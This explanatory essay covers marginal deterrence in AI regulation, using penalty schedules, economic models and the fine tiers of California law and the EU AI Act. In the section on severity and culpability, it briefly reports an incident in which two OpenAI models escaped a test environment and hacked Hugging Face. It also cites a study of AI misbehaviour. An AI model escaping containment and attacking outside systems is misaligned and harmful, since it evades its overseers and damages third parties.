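# Marginal deterrence in penalty design for AI developers and deployers

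## What is marginal deterrence, and why does it matter for AI companies?

Marginal deterrence is the incentive, created by differences between penalties, to commit a less harmful violation rather than a more harmful one. If courts punish a minor violation and a serious one equally, someone who has already decided to break the law has no legal reason to stop at the minor one. Writers on criminal punishment developed the idea in the eighteenth century, and economists gave it its current name around 1970. It matters for AI companies because the laws now coming into force for them cover violations that differ greatly in seriousness, from filing a document late to releasing a dangerous model.

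Suppose a developer (a company that builds AI models or systems) is about to miss a release date. It could make the date by publishing the required safety report with some test results missing, or by releasing the model without a required safeguard, such as software that monitors the model for attempts to break into other computers. Making the date is worth $10 million to the company, leaving out the safeguard saves another $3 million in engineering and computing, and a regulator will certainly fine the company $1 million in either case. After the fine, the company gains $9 million from the incomplete report and $12 million from leaving out the safeguard, so if it considers only money, it will leave out the safeguard.

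If the fine for the missing safeguard alone rises to $5 million, the order reverses. The less dangerous violation now nets the company $9 million and the missing safeguard $8 million, so the company still breaks the law but has a reason to do so in the less dangerous way. Ordinary deterrence concerns the earlier decision of whether to violate at all, and it depends on how large the fines are relative to the gains. At $14 million for each violation, neither shortcut would be profitable, and the company would release late. At $8 million for each, both would still be profitable, and the missing safeguard would still be ahead by $3 million, because raising both fines equally doesn't change the difference between them.

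The figures are invented, but the assumption that the worse violation saves more is realistic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security in the company's research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and it estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A safety report takes staff time, but a safeguard can also take weeks of training and a continuing share of computing power.

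Companies have faced accusations of both kinds. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public promises, but no law was at issue. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of something closer to the missing safeguard. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk, without the protections its own safety framework required. California law had by then made that framework binding. OpenAI disputes the accusation. It says the framework requires those protections only when a model can also work independently over long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

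### From Beccaria to Stigler

In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, published in the 1760s, the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria proposed that legislators rank crimes, from those that tend to dissolve society down to the smallest injustice against a private person, and match them with a scale of punishments. He argued that if two crimes of unequal harm carry equal punishment, nothing deters people from the greater one "as often as it is attended with greater advantage". Equal punishment therefore removes an obstacle only for people who stand to gain more from the worse crime, as the developer gains its extra $3 million by leaving out the safeguard.

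Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, turned the point into instructions for legislators. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists four aims of punishment in order. The first is to prevent all offences, so far as that is worthwhile. The second is to steer anyone who will offend anyway towards the less harmful of two offences. The third is to induce someone who has settled on an offence to do no more harm than the offence requires. The fourth is to achieve all this with as little burden as possible. Ordinary deterrence is the first aim, and marginal deterrence covers the second and third.

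Bentham's examples in *The Rationale of Punishment* show why the choice between crimes and the extent of a single crime need separate attention. In one, burglars inside a house can simply steal, or they can also kill. Killing makes the theft easier and improves their chance of escape, so a legislator who punishes theft as heavily as theft with murder gives them a motive for murder. In the other example, if the punishment for stealing ten shillings is the same as for stealing five, the theft of the remaining five goes unpunished. Similarly, if an AI developer must report a serious incident and the fine is the same whether the report is one day or six months late, delay after the first day adds no penalty. Bentham also noted that a legislator who imposes great punishments for small offences leaves no room to punish great offences more.

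The economist George Stigler gave marginal deterrence its name in an essay that first appeared in 1970. "Marginal" refers to the additional penalty that comes with additional harm. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) argues that punishing every offence heavily leaves no extra punishment for the worst acts. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief may as well take $5,000, and if the law prescribes execution for a minor assault as well as for murder, it does nothing further to discourage the murder. This is why Stigler thought a government on a budget should not simply set every punishment as high as it can and catch few people, even though raising a fine costs almost nothing and catching offenders requires spending on police and courts.

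Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, agree that, other things equal, penalties should rise with harm, so that people who break the law anyway still have a reason to limit the harm they do. But they warn that a steep schedule has to start with low penalties, which may be too small to deter lesser violations. For example, if a legislator cuts the fine for incomplete safety reports so that the fine for missing safeguards is larger by comparison, more companies may file incomplete reports.

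### Penalties, caps and severity

An offender weighs the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected penalty of $100. Bentham had earlier reasoned that a £10 penalty at even odds affects an offender like a certain loss of £5, so a crime that brings in £10 requires a penalty of £20. For an AI company, that probability depends on how likely a regulator is to discover the violation, decide to pursue it and prove it.

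A penalty schedule is the rule that assigns a penalty to each kind or degree of violation. A flat schedule assigns the same penalty to violations of different severity, while a graduated schedule assigns larger penalties to worse violations. Statutes usually set a cap, the highest penalty the law allows, rather than an exact sum. The cap can be an amount of money or a share of turnover (a company's total annual revenue). Violations that share a cap form a tier. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts its fines into tiers.

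Maximum penalties are a poor guide to what offenders pay. Stigler reviewed the maximums in American business statutes and found little order in them. For the essentially similar offence of cutting freight rates, a barge operator could face ten times the fine of a trucker. Stigler added that these maximums "are not actual penalties" and complained that lawyers had not studied actual penalties in enough detail.

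Severity is how bad a violation is, judged by the harm it does or the risk it creates. Culpability refers to the company's state of mind, specifically whether it acted deliberately, carelessly or in good faith. A company's culpability may not match the severity of its violation. A company that knowingly misstates a trivial figure is highly culpable for a minor violation, while an honest mistake in a safeguard can cause a disaster. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a multistate letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general allege that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. This allegation of carelessness concerns culpability,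 while the severity of the episode depends on what the models did after they escaped. Many laws also escalate penalties for companies with previous violations, regardless of how severe the new violation is.

### Developers, deployers and what they can do wrong

EU law calls a developer a provider once it places a model or system on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with one. A company can be both a developer and a deployer. California requires developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a Colorado statute due to take effect in January 2027 will require deployers that use automated systems in decisions on hiring,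 lending or housing to notify people beforehand, explain adverse decisions and allow appeals.

| Violation | A developer might | A deployer might |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete paperwork | release a model weeks before its safety report | keep no records of how it uses a hiring tool |
| False statement | claim to have run tests that it never ran | tell a regulator that staff check every decision when nobody does |
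| Failure to report an incident | stay silent after a model escapes its test environment | stay silent after a medical tool gives dangerous advice |
| Missing safeguard | release a model without the required monitoring | reject loan applicants by machine and offer no appeal |
| Prohibited use | sell a system for a purpose the law bans | use AI to infer its employees' emotions, which EU law forbids outside medical and safety purposes |

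Severity varies within each of these kinds of violation. A page missing from a safety report may be a clerical error, or it may be the page that would have revealed a missing safeguard. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the developer xAI published its own rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, then a week later released one that scored 71.9%. xAI defended the release. If a law had made the rule binding, a fine for "exceeding the threshold" would treat scores of 51% and 71.9% alike unless the law scaled the fine to the score.

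### Three ways for a schedule to be flat

A law may set the same maximum fine for every type of violation. In California, large developers face a maximum of $1 million per violation, whichever of the statute's requirements they breach, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Fines can still vary below the cap, and Nolan reports that penalties in California depend on the severity and duration of the breach. But two violations that both deserve more than $1 million will both receive $1 million, even if one is more serious than the other.

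A law may also have several caps and still produce one typical fine. If the caps are $1 million and $10 million but regulators settle nearly every case for about $200,000, companies will learn to expect $200,000. Conversely, crimes with the same legal penalty can be punished differently in practice. In 1748, Montesquieu explained that robbers in England rarely killed, even though robbery and murder both carried the death penalty, because only robbers could hope to be transported to the colonies instead. Bentham thought a guaranteed difference in the penalty would work better than an uncertain hope of mercy.

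Finally, fines may differ both in law and as imposed while the expected penalties are equal. Suppose the chance of a fine is 90% for a missing safety report, which anyone can notice, and 10% for a missing safeguard, which is hidden inside the company. If the fines are $1 million and $9 million, the expected penalty is $900,000 for each. Enforcement can also increase the difference in expected penalties. Polinsky and Shavell note that police can deter kidnappers from killing by putting more effort into catching those who do. Where an authority monitors all acts at the same rate, any difference has to come from how often it prosecutes and how heavily it punishes. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) analyses this case.

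An act that no rule covers has an expected penalty of zero, however serious the act is. The Hugging Face hack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by AI models, concludes that nearly all the incidents it reviews also appear to fall outside the state's reporting duty.

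Of the three, equality of expected penalties is most directly relevant to a company's choice, though the company acts on its own estimate of those penalties. In the first years of a law, before regulators have fined anyone, the penalty cap may be almost the only information it has for making that estimate.

### The question for AI law

California's statute has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify* that risks which were hypothetical when it passed have since become documented incidents. The statute covers matters of very different severity, from whether a company publishes its documents to catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The question is whether laws that punish minor and severe AI safety violations alike remove a company's reason to limit how bad a violation is.

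One reason for doubt is that a fine is only part of what a violation costs. A company whose model causes a disaster can also expect lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, and those losses grow with the harm even if the fine does not. Bentham knew that forces outside the law, such as public opinion, also restrain people, but he advised legislators to set punishments without relying on those forces, because nobody can predict how strong they will be.

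## When does a flat penalty push a company towards worse violations?

Let s be the severity of a violation, b(s) the company's gain from it, F(s) the fine, and p(s) the probability that the company has to pay. The expected penalty is p(s)F(s), and a company that cares only about money picks the severity that maximizes b(s) − p(s)F(s). If that difference is negative at every severity, the company obeys the law.

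A company that is planning a violation will make it slightly worse as long as the extra gain exceeds the extra expected penalty. It stops where the two are equal:

b′(s) = p′(s)F(s) + p(s)F′(s)

A prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with severity, so the right-hand side is the slope of the expected penalty. It has two parts because a worse violation may be more likely to bring a fine, or may bring a larger one. If neither the probability nor the size of the fine changes with severity, the slope is zero, and the company makes the violation worse until it gains nothing by going further.

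### A worked example

Suppose a developer can gain $40 million from a minor violation or $100 million from a severe one, but cannot commit both. In either case, the regulator has a 50% chance of catching and fining it. The table shows the developer's expected gain after fines, in millions of dollars, under five penalty schedules.

| Fine for minor violation | Fine for severe violation | Net gain, minor | Net gain, severe | Company's choice |
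|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | −35 | +25 | severe |
| 60 | 250 | +10 | −25 | minor |
| 250 | 250 | −85 | −25 | neither |
| 90 | 250 | −5 | −25 | neither |
| 20 | 150 | +30 | +25 | minor |

A flat fine of $150 million, an expected penalty of $75 million, leaves only the severe violation profitable. Fines of $60 million for the minor violation and $250 million for the severe one lead the company to choose the minor one instead. But a flat fine of $250 million deters both violations, as do separate fines of $90 million and $250 million, so a flat schedule does no harm in this example if the legislature can set fines that high.

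If the law caps fines at $150 million, the severe violation will always net the company at least $25 million. The regulator can then divert the company to the minor violation only by making it more profitable than that, which requires a minor fine below $30 million. If the severe violation were worth more than $115 million, even abolishing the minor fine would not divert the company.

Lowering the fine for minor violations also tempts companies that weren't considering a severe one, as Polinsky and Shavell warn. A developer whose only opportunity is a minor violation, worth the same $40 million, complies if the fine is $150 million but violates if it is $20 million. If a severe violation does ten times the harm of a minor one, each company that switches from severe to minor because of the lower fine saves the harm of nine minor violations. The lower fine therefore reduces total harm as long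 as it tempts fewer than nine new violators for every company that switches. A flat schedule does harm only where some companies would commit a violation despite the penalty.

### The argument for maximum fines

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1968), which began the modern economics of enforcement, compared ways of producing the same expected penalty. A 50% chance of a $150 million fine and a 5% chance of a $1.5 billion fine both come to $75 million. If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the two policies deter equally well, but the second needs far fewer investigators. By this reasoning, an authority should keep raising the fine and cutting detection. If it does so for every offence, every fine rises to the most that the offender can pay, and the schedule becomes flat.

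Becker's argument for extreme fines with rare detection holds if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it. The data on American felonies that he reviewed suggested that criminals respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, which he read as a sign that they like risk. For such people, extreme fines with rare detection are no longer the best policy. He also observed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. He knew that offenders substitute one offence for another, but he mentioned this only in a footnote and included it in a catch-all variable for other influences on crime. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* found from data on prison inmates that actual sentences in the United States do rise with the level of the offence.

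In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1989; journal version 1992), Shavell found that penalties may have to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among harmful acts than when each person could commit only one. Polinsky and Shavell explain why with a model, which can be illustrated with an example. Suppose the minor violation does $50 million of harm and the severe one $200 million, with a 50% chance of detection and a maximum fine of $150 million. If no company has the opportunity to commit both, the best fine for the minor violation is $100 million. The expected penalty then equals the harm, so a company commits the violation only if it gains more than others lose. The fine for the severe violation is set at the maximum, but its expected value is $75 million, far less than the harm.

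The minor fine should be lower when companies can choose between the two violations than when they can't. A company that would gain $55 million from the minor violation and $80 million from the severe one expects to net $5 million either way. If the minor fine drops from $100 million to $98 million, this company switches to the minor violation, which reduces the harm by $150 million and the company's gain by $25 million. The same cut tempts previously compliant companies that would gain between $49 million and $50 million from the minor violation, but each would gain almost as much as the harm it causes, so society loses very little.

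This calculation counts the company's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that anyone counts a murderer's or an arsonist's satisfaction that way. The gain from skipping a safety report is less objectionable because it is staff time the company can use elsewhere, but a legislature may still decide to ignore it. If it does, each newly tempted violation costs society the full $50 million, and the loss from a small cut in the minor fine is no longer close to zero. Whether the cut is worthwhile then depends on how many companies it diverts and how many it tempts, as in the nine-to-one calculation above.

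Shavell's result also requires that the authority catch both kinds of violation at the same rate. He found that if it can set its detection effort separately for each, the best penalties for the two are equal, because the authority can steer offenders away from the worse violation by catching it more often. A flat fine is then compatible with marginal deterrence.

### One inspection, many violations

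A separate reason for graduated fines would hold even if no company ever chose between violations. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991), also by Shavell, distinguishes enforcement effort aimed at one kind of offence from effort that uncovers many kinds. A police officer beside a road sees drivers who litter as well as drivers who speed. Similarly, an inspector reviewing a developer's safety files may find a late report, a false statement and a missing safeguard.

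When the same inspections catch both minor and serious violations, Becker's proposal to inspect less and raise fines doesn't work. The authority has to detect the worst violations fairly often, because their fines are already at the maximum and cannot rise to make up for fewer inspections. Those inspections also catch minor violations, so the fines for minor violations don't need to be extreme. The best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, up to the maximum. At 50% detection and a maximum of $150 million, a violation that does $20 million of harm should bring a fine of $40 million, and one that does $60 million should bring $120 million. Every violation that does $75 million of harm or more brings the same $150 million fine, so even this schedule is flat for the most harmful violations.

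Mookherjee and Png consider a harmful activity with many levels, all monitored at the same rate. They conclude that the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm at the lower levels, and that some very minor acts should be legal. The worked example suggests why. If the mildest acts are penalized, the penalties for worse acts have to be higher too, and if there is a ceiling, that leaves less difference between the penalties for the middle and top levels. Prosecution also costs money. When an act does almost no harm, punishing it isn't worth the expense or the smaller difference between penalties. For more harmful acts, they find that the expected penalty may need to rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on whether monitoring costs more than prosecution and punishment.

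This leniency probably should not extend to safety paperwork. A late report may harm nobody directly, but a regulator may rely on reports to discover missing safeguards. If going without the report lowers the chance of detecting a severe violation from 50% to 30%, the expected penalty for that violation falls from $75 million to $45 million. A legislator who counts only the late report's direct harm, and not the severe violations it helps to hide, will set the fine too low.

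### When investigators are scarce

In the models so far, an authority can pursue every case that meets its criteria. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) starts from the observation that tax inspectorates, regulators and police forces cannot hire staff at short notice. In its basic model, an authority can investigate only one of two potential offenders. It receives a rough signal of what each has done and investigates whichever looks worse, so each offender's risk of being investigated depends on how the other behaves.

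In an invented example that fits the model, two developers can each gain $52 million from a severe violation or $26 million from a moderate one, and the maximum fine is $100 million. An investigation always reveals what the company did. If both companies behave alike, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. If one commits a severe violation and the other complies, the violator's chance is 80%. If they are one step apart (severe and moderate, or moderate and compliant), the company that behaves worse has a 68% chance and the other has a 32% chance.

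Under a flat fine of $100 million, a developer whose rival complies would expect to lose $28 million by committing a severe violation, so it complies too. If its rival commits a severe violation, the developer would net $2 million by doing the same, so it does. Both situations are self-sustaining, and Bond and Hagerty call the second a crime wave. A developer in a crime wave would not switch to a moderate violation, because it would expect to lose $6 million.

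If the fine for the moderate violation falls to $60 million, a developer in the wave of severe violations can raise its payoff from $2 million to $6.8 million by switching to the moderate one. Its rival then looks worse by comparison and faces a 68% chance of investigation. The rival would lose $16 million by staying with the severe violation and $4 million by copying the moderate one, so it complies. The first developer now stands out beside a compliant rival and would lose $14.8 million by continuing the moderate violation, so it complies too. The lower fine has ended the severe violations, and neither developer commits the moderate one.

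The same policy can introduce violations in an industry that already complies. With a moderate fine of $30 million, a developer whose rival obeys the law would net $5.6 million from the moderate violation. Bond and Hagerty prove that if crime waves occur, the first effect of reducing the moderate penalty from the maximum is always less crime. If the industry settles on the lowest level of crime that can sustain itself, the first effect is often more crime. The right fine for a moderate violation therefore depends on what a company's competitors are doing, which matters where a few developers watch one another closely.

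Bond and Hagerty also find that greater investigative capacity can, under some conditions, increase severe crime. When everyone is committing moderate violations, additional investigations increase the risk more for a moderate offender than for someone who does something worse, because the worst offender was already the most likely to be investigated. Spending the money instead on better information about whom to investigate avoids this problem in their model. For an AI regulator, that could mean hiring engineers who can interpret test results before hiring more people to handle cases.

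### Violations that are alternatives and violations that add up

Lowering the fine for a minor violation can divert a company from a severe one only if the minor violation replaces the severe one. This is true of the developer in a hurry, because either shortcut lets it meet its release date. But a company can also commit both violations, for example by omitting a safeguard and filing an incomplete report. If each violation brings its own gain and its own fine, the company decides on each separately. Suppose it gains $40 million from the minor violation and $100 million from the severe one. With a flat fine of $150 million, it commits only the severe violation. Cutting the minor fine to $20 million doesn't prevent the severe violation and leads the company to commit the minor one too.

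Fining each violation separately can also make the total penalty rise with the seriousness of the misconduct, even when every fine is the same. If a law sets a fine of $150 million per violation, serious misconduct that consists of ten violations brings $1.5 billion in fines. A flat fine per violation removes the incentive to limit harm mainly when serious misconduct counts as a single violation, such as one release of one dangerous model.

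A ceiling on the total has the opposite effect. Suppose the penalty is $150 million for everything an investigation finds, and a company discovers that it has already broken the law by mistake. It can now commit a further violation worth $60 million without adding to its expected penalty, provided that this doesn't make detection more likely. If the company had not already broken the law, the same violation would have left it with an expected loss of $15 million. A flat total can therefore worsen the conduct of companies that the fine would have deterred before their first violation.

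Severity may also depend on what a company does after the initial violation. Lionel (2015), in *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution*, analyses offences that may cause either a basic or an aggravated harm, where the offender can pay to make the aggravated harm less likely. A developer that releases a model unlawfully, for example, might still spend $5 million on monitoring that lowers the chance of a disaster from 20% to 5%. With 50% detection, the monitoring reduces the developer's expected fine by 7.5% of the difference between the fines for the two harms, so that difference has to exceed about $67 million for the monitoring to save money. Fines of $60 million and $150 million meet this condition, but raising the lower fine to $100 million would remove the financial incentive to monitor. Lionel concludes that the fine for the basic harm should stay below the maximum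 even when that harm is severe.

### Can more detection replace higher fines?

At a flat fine of $150 million, the severe violation in the worked example is no longer profitable once the chance of a fine exceeds two-thirds. Raising that chance from 50% to 70% for severe violations alone increases the expected penalty as much as raising the fine to $210 million would. Bond and Hagerty point out that this weakens the usual case for graduated fines. An authority that can see warning signs of severity could set every fine at the maximum and investigate cases with those signs more often.

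To investigate severe violations more often than minor ones, an authority has to recognise a severe case before it investigates, and a missing safeguard may look like an ordinary release from outside. The authority also has to be able to search for severe violations separately. An inspector who reads the whole safety file will find the minor violations too, so detection rises for both. And an authority with a fixed staff saves no money by investigating minor cases less often, so the policy loses its financial appeal.

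Higher fines can also lead offenders to work harder to avoid detection, a response that Polinsky and Shavell (1990) consider in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*. If raising a fine from $150 million to $250 million leads companies to conceal so much that detection drops from 50% to 30%, the expected penalty remains at $75 million. Polinsky and Shavell find that this response can make the best fine either higher or lower than it would otherwise be.

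### Does the fine have to match the harm?

An expected penalty equal to the harm at every level would produce marginal deterrence automatically. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory that dumps waste into a lake, causing $100 of harm per gallon. If its expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, each additional gallon adds $100 to the expected fine, which equals the harm that gallon causes.

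But marginal deterrence requires much less than this. A company will prefer the minor violation to the severe one if the severe one's expected penalty is higher by more than the extra gain. In the worked example the gains differ by $60 million, so at 50% detection the fines must differ by more than $120 million. The amount of harm doesn't affect this calculation. If a severe violation does a hundred times the damage of a minor one but saves the company only slightly more money, a slightly larger fine is enough to change the company's choice.

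The best penalty may jump sharply as harm increases. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, weighs deterrence against the cost of punishing innocent people. In his numerical example, an increase in harm from 15 to 16 units raises the best penalty from 3.20 to 21.91. He imagines casual offenders, whom a small penalty deters, and serious offenders, who respond only to a very large one. Penalties in between deter few additional people and do more harm to the wrongly convicted, so the penalty should stay low until the harm justifies the high one. Rasmusen assumes that each crime is independent, but he expects such jumps to remain if offenders can substitute one crime for another, since substitution calls for a steeper schedule.

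This partly supports laws that sort violations into a few widely spaced tiers. A company near a boundary has a strong reason to stay below it. Once it crosses, it has no further reason to hold back until it approaches the next boundary, so where the boundaries are set matters as much as how far apart the fines are.

Mistakes in grading violations also narrow the gap between expected penalties. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both weaken deterrence, because they bring the expected penalties for guilt and innocence closer together. Mistakes about severity have the same effect. With fines of $60 million and $250 million, the expected penalties are $95 million apart. If the regulator mistakes one kind of violation for the other a fifth of the time, the difference shrinks to $57 million, which is less than the $60 million difference in gains. A company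 whose gains were $10 million higher on both violations would then choose the severe one, because it would expect to net $4 million from it and only $1 million from the minor one.

### Penalties that vary with more than severity

In the models, severity is a single scale. Raskolnikov, in *Six Degrees of Graduation*, objects that real sanctions vary along at least six dimensions: how far the conduct departs from what the law permits, the size of the violation, the offender's state of mind, the effort made to comply, the likelihood of detection, and past offences. His main example is American tax law, where civil penalties run from zero to 75% of the unpaid tax and a single rule on substantial understatements combines five of the six dimensions. He argues that economists understand penalties that rise with the size of the violation fairly well, but have made much less progress with departure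 from the law, state of mind and past offences, which matter a great deal in practice.

A violation that involves more money can be less blatant. One taxpayer may evade ten dollars outright, while another saves a million through a cautious reading of an unclear rule. A fine that grows only with the sum at stake would punish the second taxpayer more.

Raskolnikov's discussion of unclear rules also suggests that a flat fine can still discourage severe violations. When a law requires reasonable care, a company that falls far short is more likely to lose its case than one that falls slightly short, so the expected penalty rises with the severity of the violation even though the fine is fixed. If a slight shortfall in safeguards has a 20% chance of bringing the $150 million fine and a gross one has an 80% chance, the expected penalties are $30 million and $120 million. With the same gains as before,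 the company would net $10 million from the minor violation and lose $20 million on the severe one, so it chooses the minor one. This effect fades once liability is nearly certain, because the probability can hardly rise further, and it is absent when the rule is clear, as with a filing deadline.

Adjusting fines for other dimensions, such as intent, can obscure the difference the law intends between minor and severe violations. Suppose the fine is $60 million for a minor violation and $250 million for a severe one, and the regulator halves it for an honest mistake and doubles it for a deliberate breach. An honest severe violation then costs $125 million and a deliberate minor one $120 million. A company deliberately choosing between the two still faces $120 million and $500 million, so its incentive to pick the minor violation is stronger than it would be without the adjustment. But other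 companies may see only the published fines of $120 million and $125 million, and conclude that severity hardly matters.

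## Do the EU AI Act's fines rise with the severity of the violation?

The maximum fines in the EU's AI Act depend mainly on which duty a company breaches, and much less on how badly. Banned uses of AI carry the highest maximum, but a trivial breach and a grave breach of the same duty share a cap. Developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) face a single cap for every kind of violation. Any further difference in penalties depends on regulators, who decide how far below the cap to set each fine and whether to order a company to change or withdraw a product.

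The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed some duties and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, new powers over certain AI systems. Article 99 sets the fines for systems, the Act's term for products such as chatbots and hiring tools. Article 101 sets the fines for general-purpose models, which are components that run inside systems.

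### Three caps for three kinds of duty

The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* has three tiers of fines. Each tier has a cap in euros and a cap as a share of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, and the higher cap applies to larger companies.

| Violation | Cap | Cap for a turnover of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion |
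| Most other duties of providers and deployers | 3% or €15 million | €600 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request | 1% or €7.5 million | €200 million |

The gap between the top two caps is large enough to influence a company's choice. Suppose the company in the table expects the maximum fine for either violation, and authorities have a 50% chance of catching it. The expected penalty is €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for a breach in the middle tier. The company will prefer the banned practice only if it is worth at least €400 million more than the breach.

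For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, each cap is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million faces caps of €1.4 million, €600,000 and €200,000, in the same proportions as the large company's. To ease the burden on "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm, the 2026 amendments extended the lower figure to them, but only for the two lower tiers. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a cap of €35 million for a banned practice and €3 million for most other violations. Small mid-caps now have the steepest schedule in the Act, since this company's top cap is nearly 12 times its middle cap, while a large company's is a little over twice its middle cap.

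Within each tier, severity has no effect on the cap. Article 50, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a shop that uses cameras to analyse customers' emotions must post a notice, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. A shop that leaves its notice down for a day and a company that spreads an unlabelled fake video of a candidate before an election face the same 3% cap.

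The tiers can also put violations in the wrong order. An employer that illegally uses AI to infer the moods of ten employees for a week faces the 7% cap, while a provider whose defective control software endangers a power grid will face only the 3% cap. The legislators regarded the banned practices as "particularly harmful and abusive", which is probably true of most of them but not of every instance. Sorting by duty does help regulators avoid mistakes in grading violations, which weaken marginal deterrence, because they can usually establish which duty a company breached more easily than how much risk it created.

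Much of the middle tier does not yet apply. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The amendments postponed the duties for those tools to December 2027, and for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Until December 2027, a bank that runs a loan-scoring tool without proper human oversight risks no fine under the AI Act, although other laws may apply. A company that fails to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot already risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

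### From the cap to the actual fine

Authorities must consider all relevant circumstances when they set a fine under Article 99. Paragraph 7 lists ten factors, which fall into six groups.

| What the factor concerns | What the authority considers |
|---|---|
| Severity | the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and its consequences, the system's purpose, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered |
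| Culpability | whether the company acted deliberately or negligently, and what technical and organisational precautions it had taken |
| Response | cooperation with the authority, whether the company reported the violation itself, and what it did to reduce the harm |
| Gain | any money the company made or losses it avoided, along with other aggravating or mitigating circumstances |
| The company | size, turnover and market share |
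| Other fines | fines for the same violation, or under other laws for the same conduct |

An authority that uses this list well can produce marginal deterrence. Considering gravity and damage raises the fine for worse violations, and considering duration raises it the longer a violation continues. Knowing the company's gain helps the authority judge how far apart to set the fines. A discount for reducing harm gives a company that has already broken the law a reason to limit the damage.

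The list doesn't weight the factors, however, and authorities need to consider each one only "as appropriate", so one authority might give most weight to intent and another to damage. Depending on the country, a deliberate violation that hurt nobody could then bring a larger or smaller fine than a careless one that hurt thousands. Raskolnikov's point about penalties that vary along several dimensions applies here, because a company that looks only at the final amounts may not be able to tell how much of the difference between fines was due to severity.

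### One cap for developers of general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single cap on fines for model developers, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is the same whether a developer breaches its duties under the Act, withholds information or supplies misleading information, ignores a measure that the Commission requested, or refuses to let the Commission examine a model.

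The Act requires developers of the most capable models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risks their models create. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces the same €600 million cap whether it releases such a model with no protection against use in cyberattacks or fails to hand over one document. Under Article 99, by contrast, the cap for giving an authority a misleading answer is lower than for most other violations, which may make lying about a violation attractive. A single cap avoids that problem, and it also makes sense because a missing document can conceal something much worse.

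When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made, including those in an official code of practice. Unlike Article 99, Article 101 doesn't mention the number of victims, the damage or the company's gain. The Commission can presumably count damage as part of gravity, but it has less guidance than national authorities do.

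Intent and negligence affect the size of a fine under Article 99, whereas Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that took proper care therefore pays nothing under Article 101, however bad the outcome. The requirement to prove fault may itself create some marginal deterrence, because gross negligence is easier to prove than a slight lapse.

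Article 101 does not lower the maximum fine for small developers. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million under that article, three-quarters of its annual revenue. The same start-up could be fined at most €600,000 for breaching a duty in Article 99's middle tier.

Article 101 also doesn't specify whether the 3% cap applies to each fine or to the total for all the violations the Commission finds. If it applies to the total, a developer already facing the maximum fine of €600 million for ignoring systemic risks could also withhold documents without risking a larger fine. If it applies to each violation separately, the fines for both could reach €1.2 billion, so the developer would still have an incentive to stop at one.

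### Daily charges until a company obeys

The 2026 amendments added a different kind of penalty for some systems, a daily charge that runs until a company obeys an order. *Article 75c*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, to impose these periodic penalty payments.

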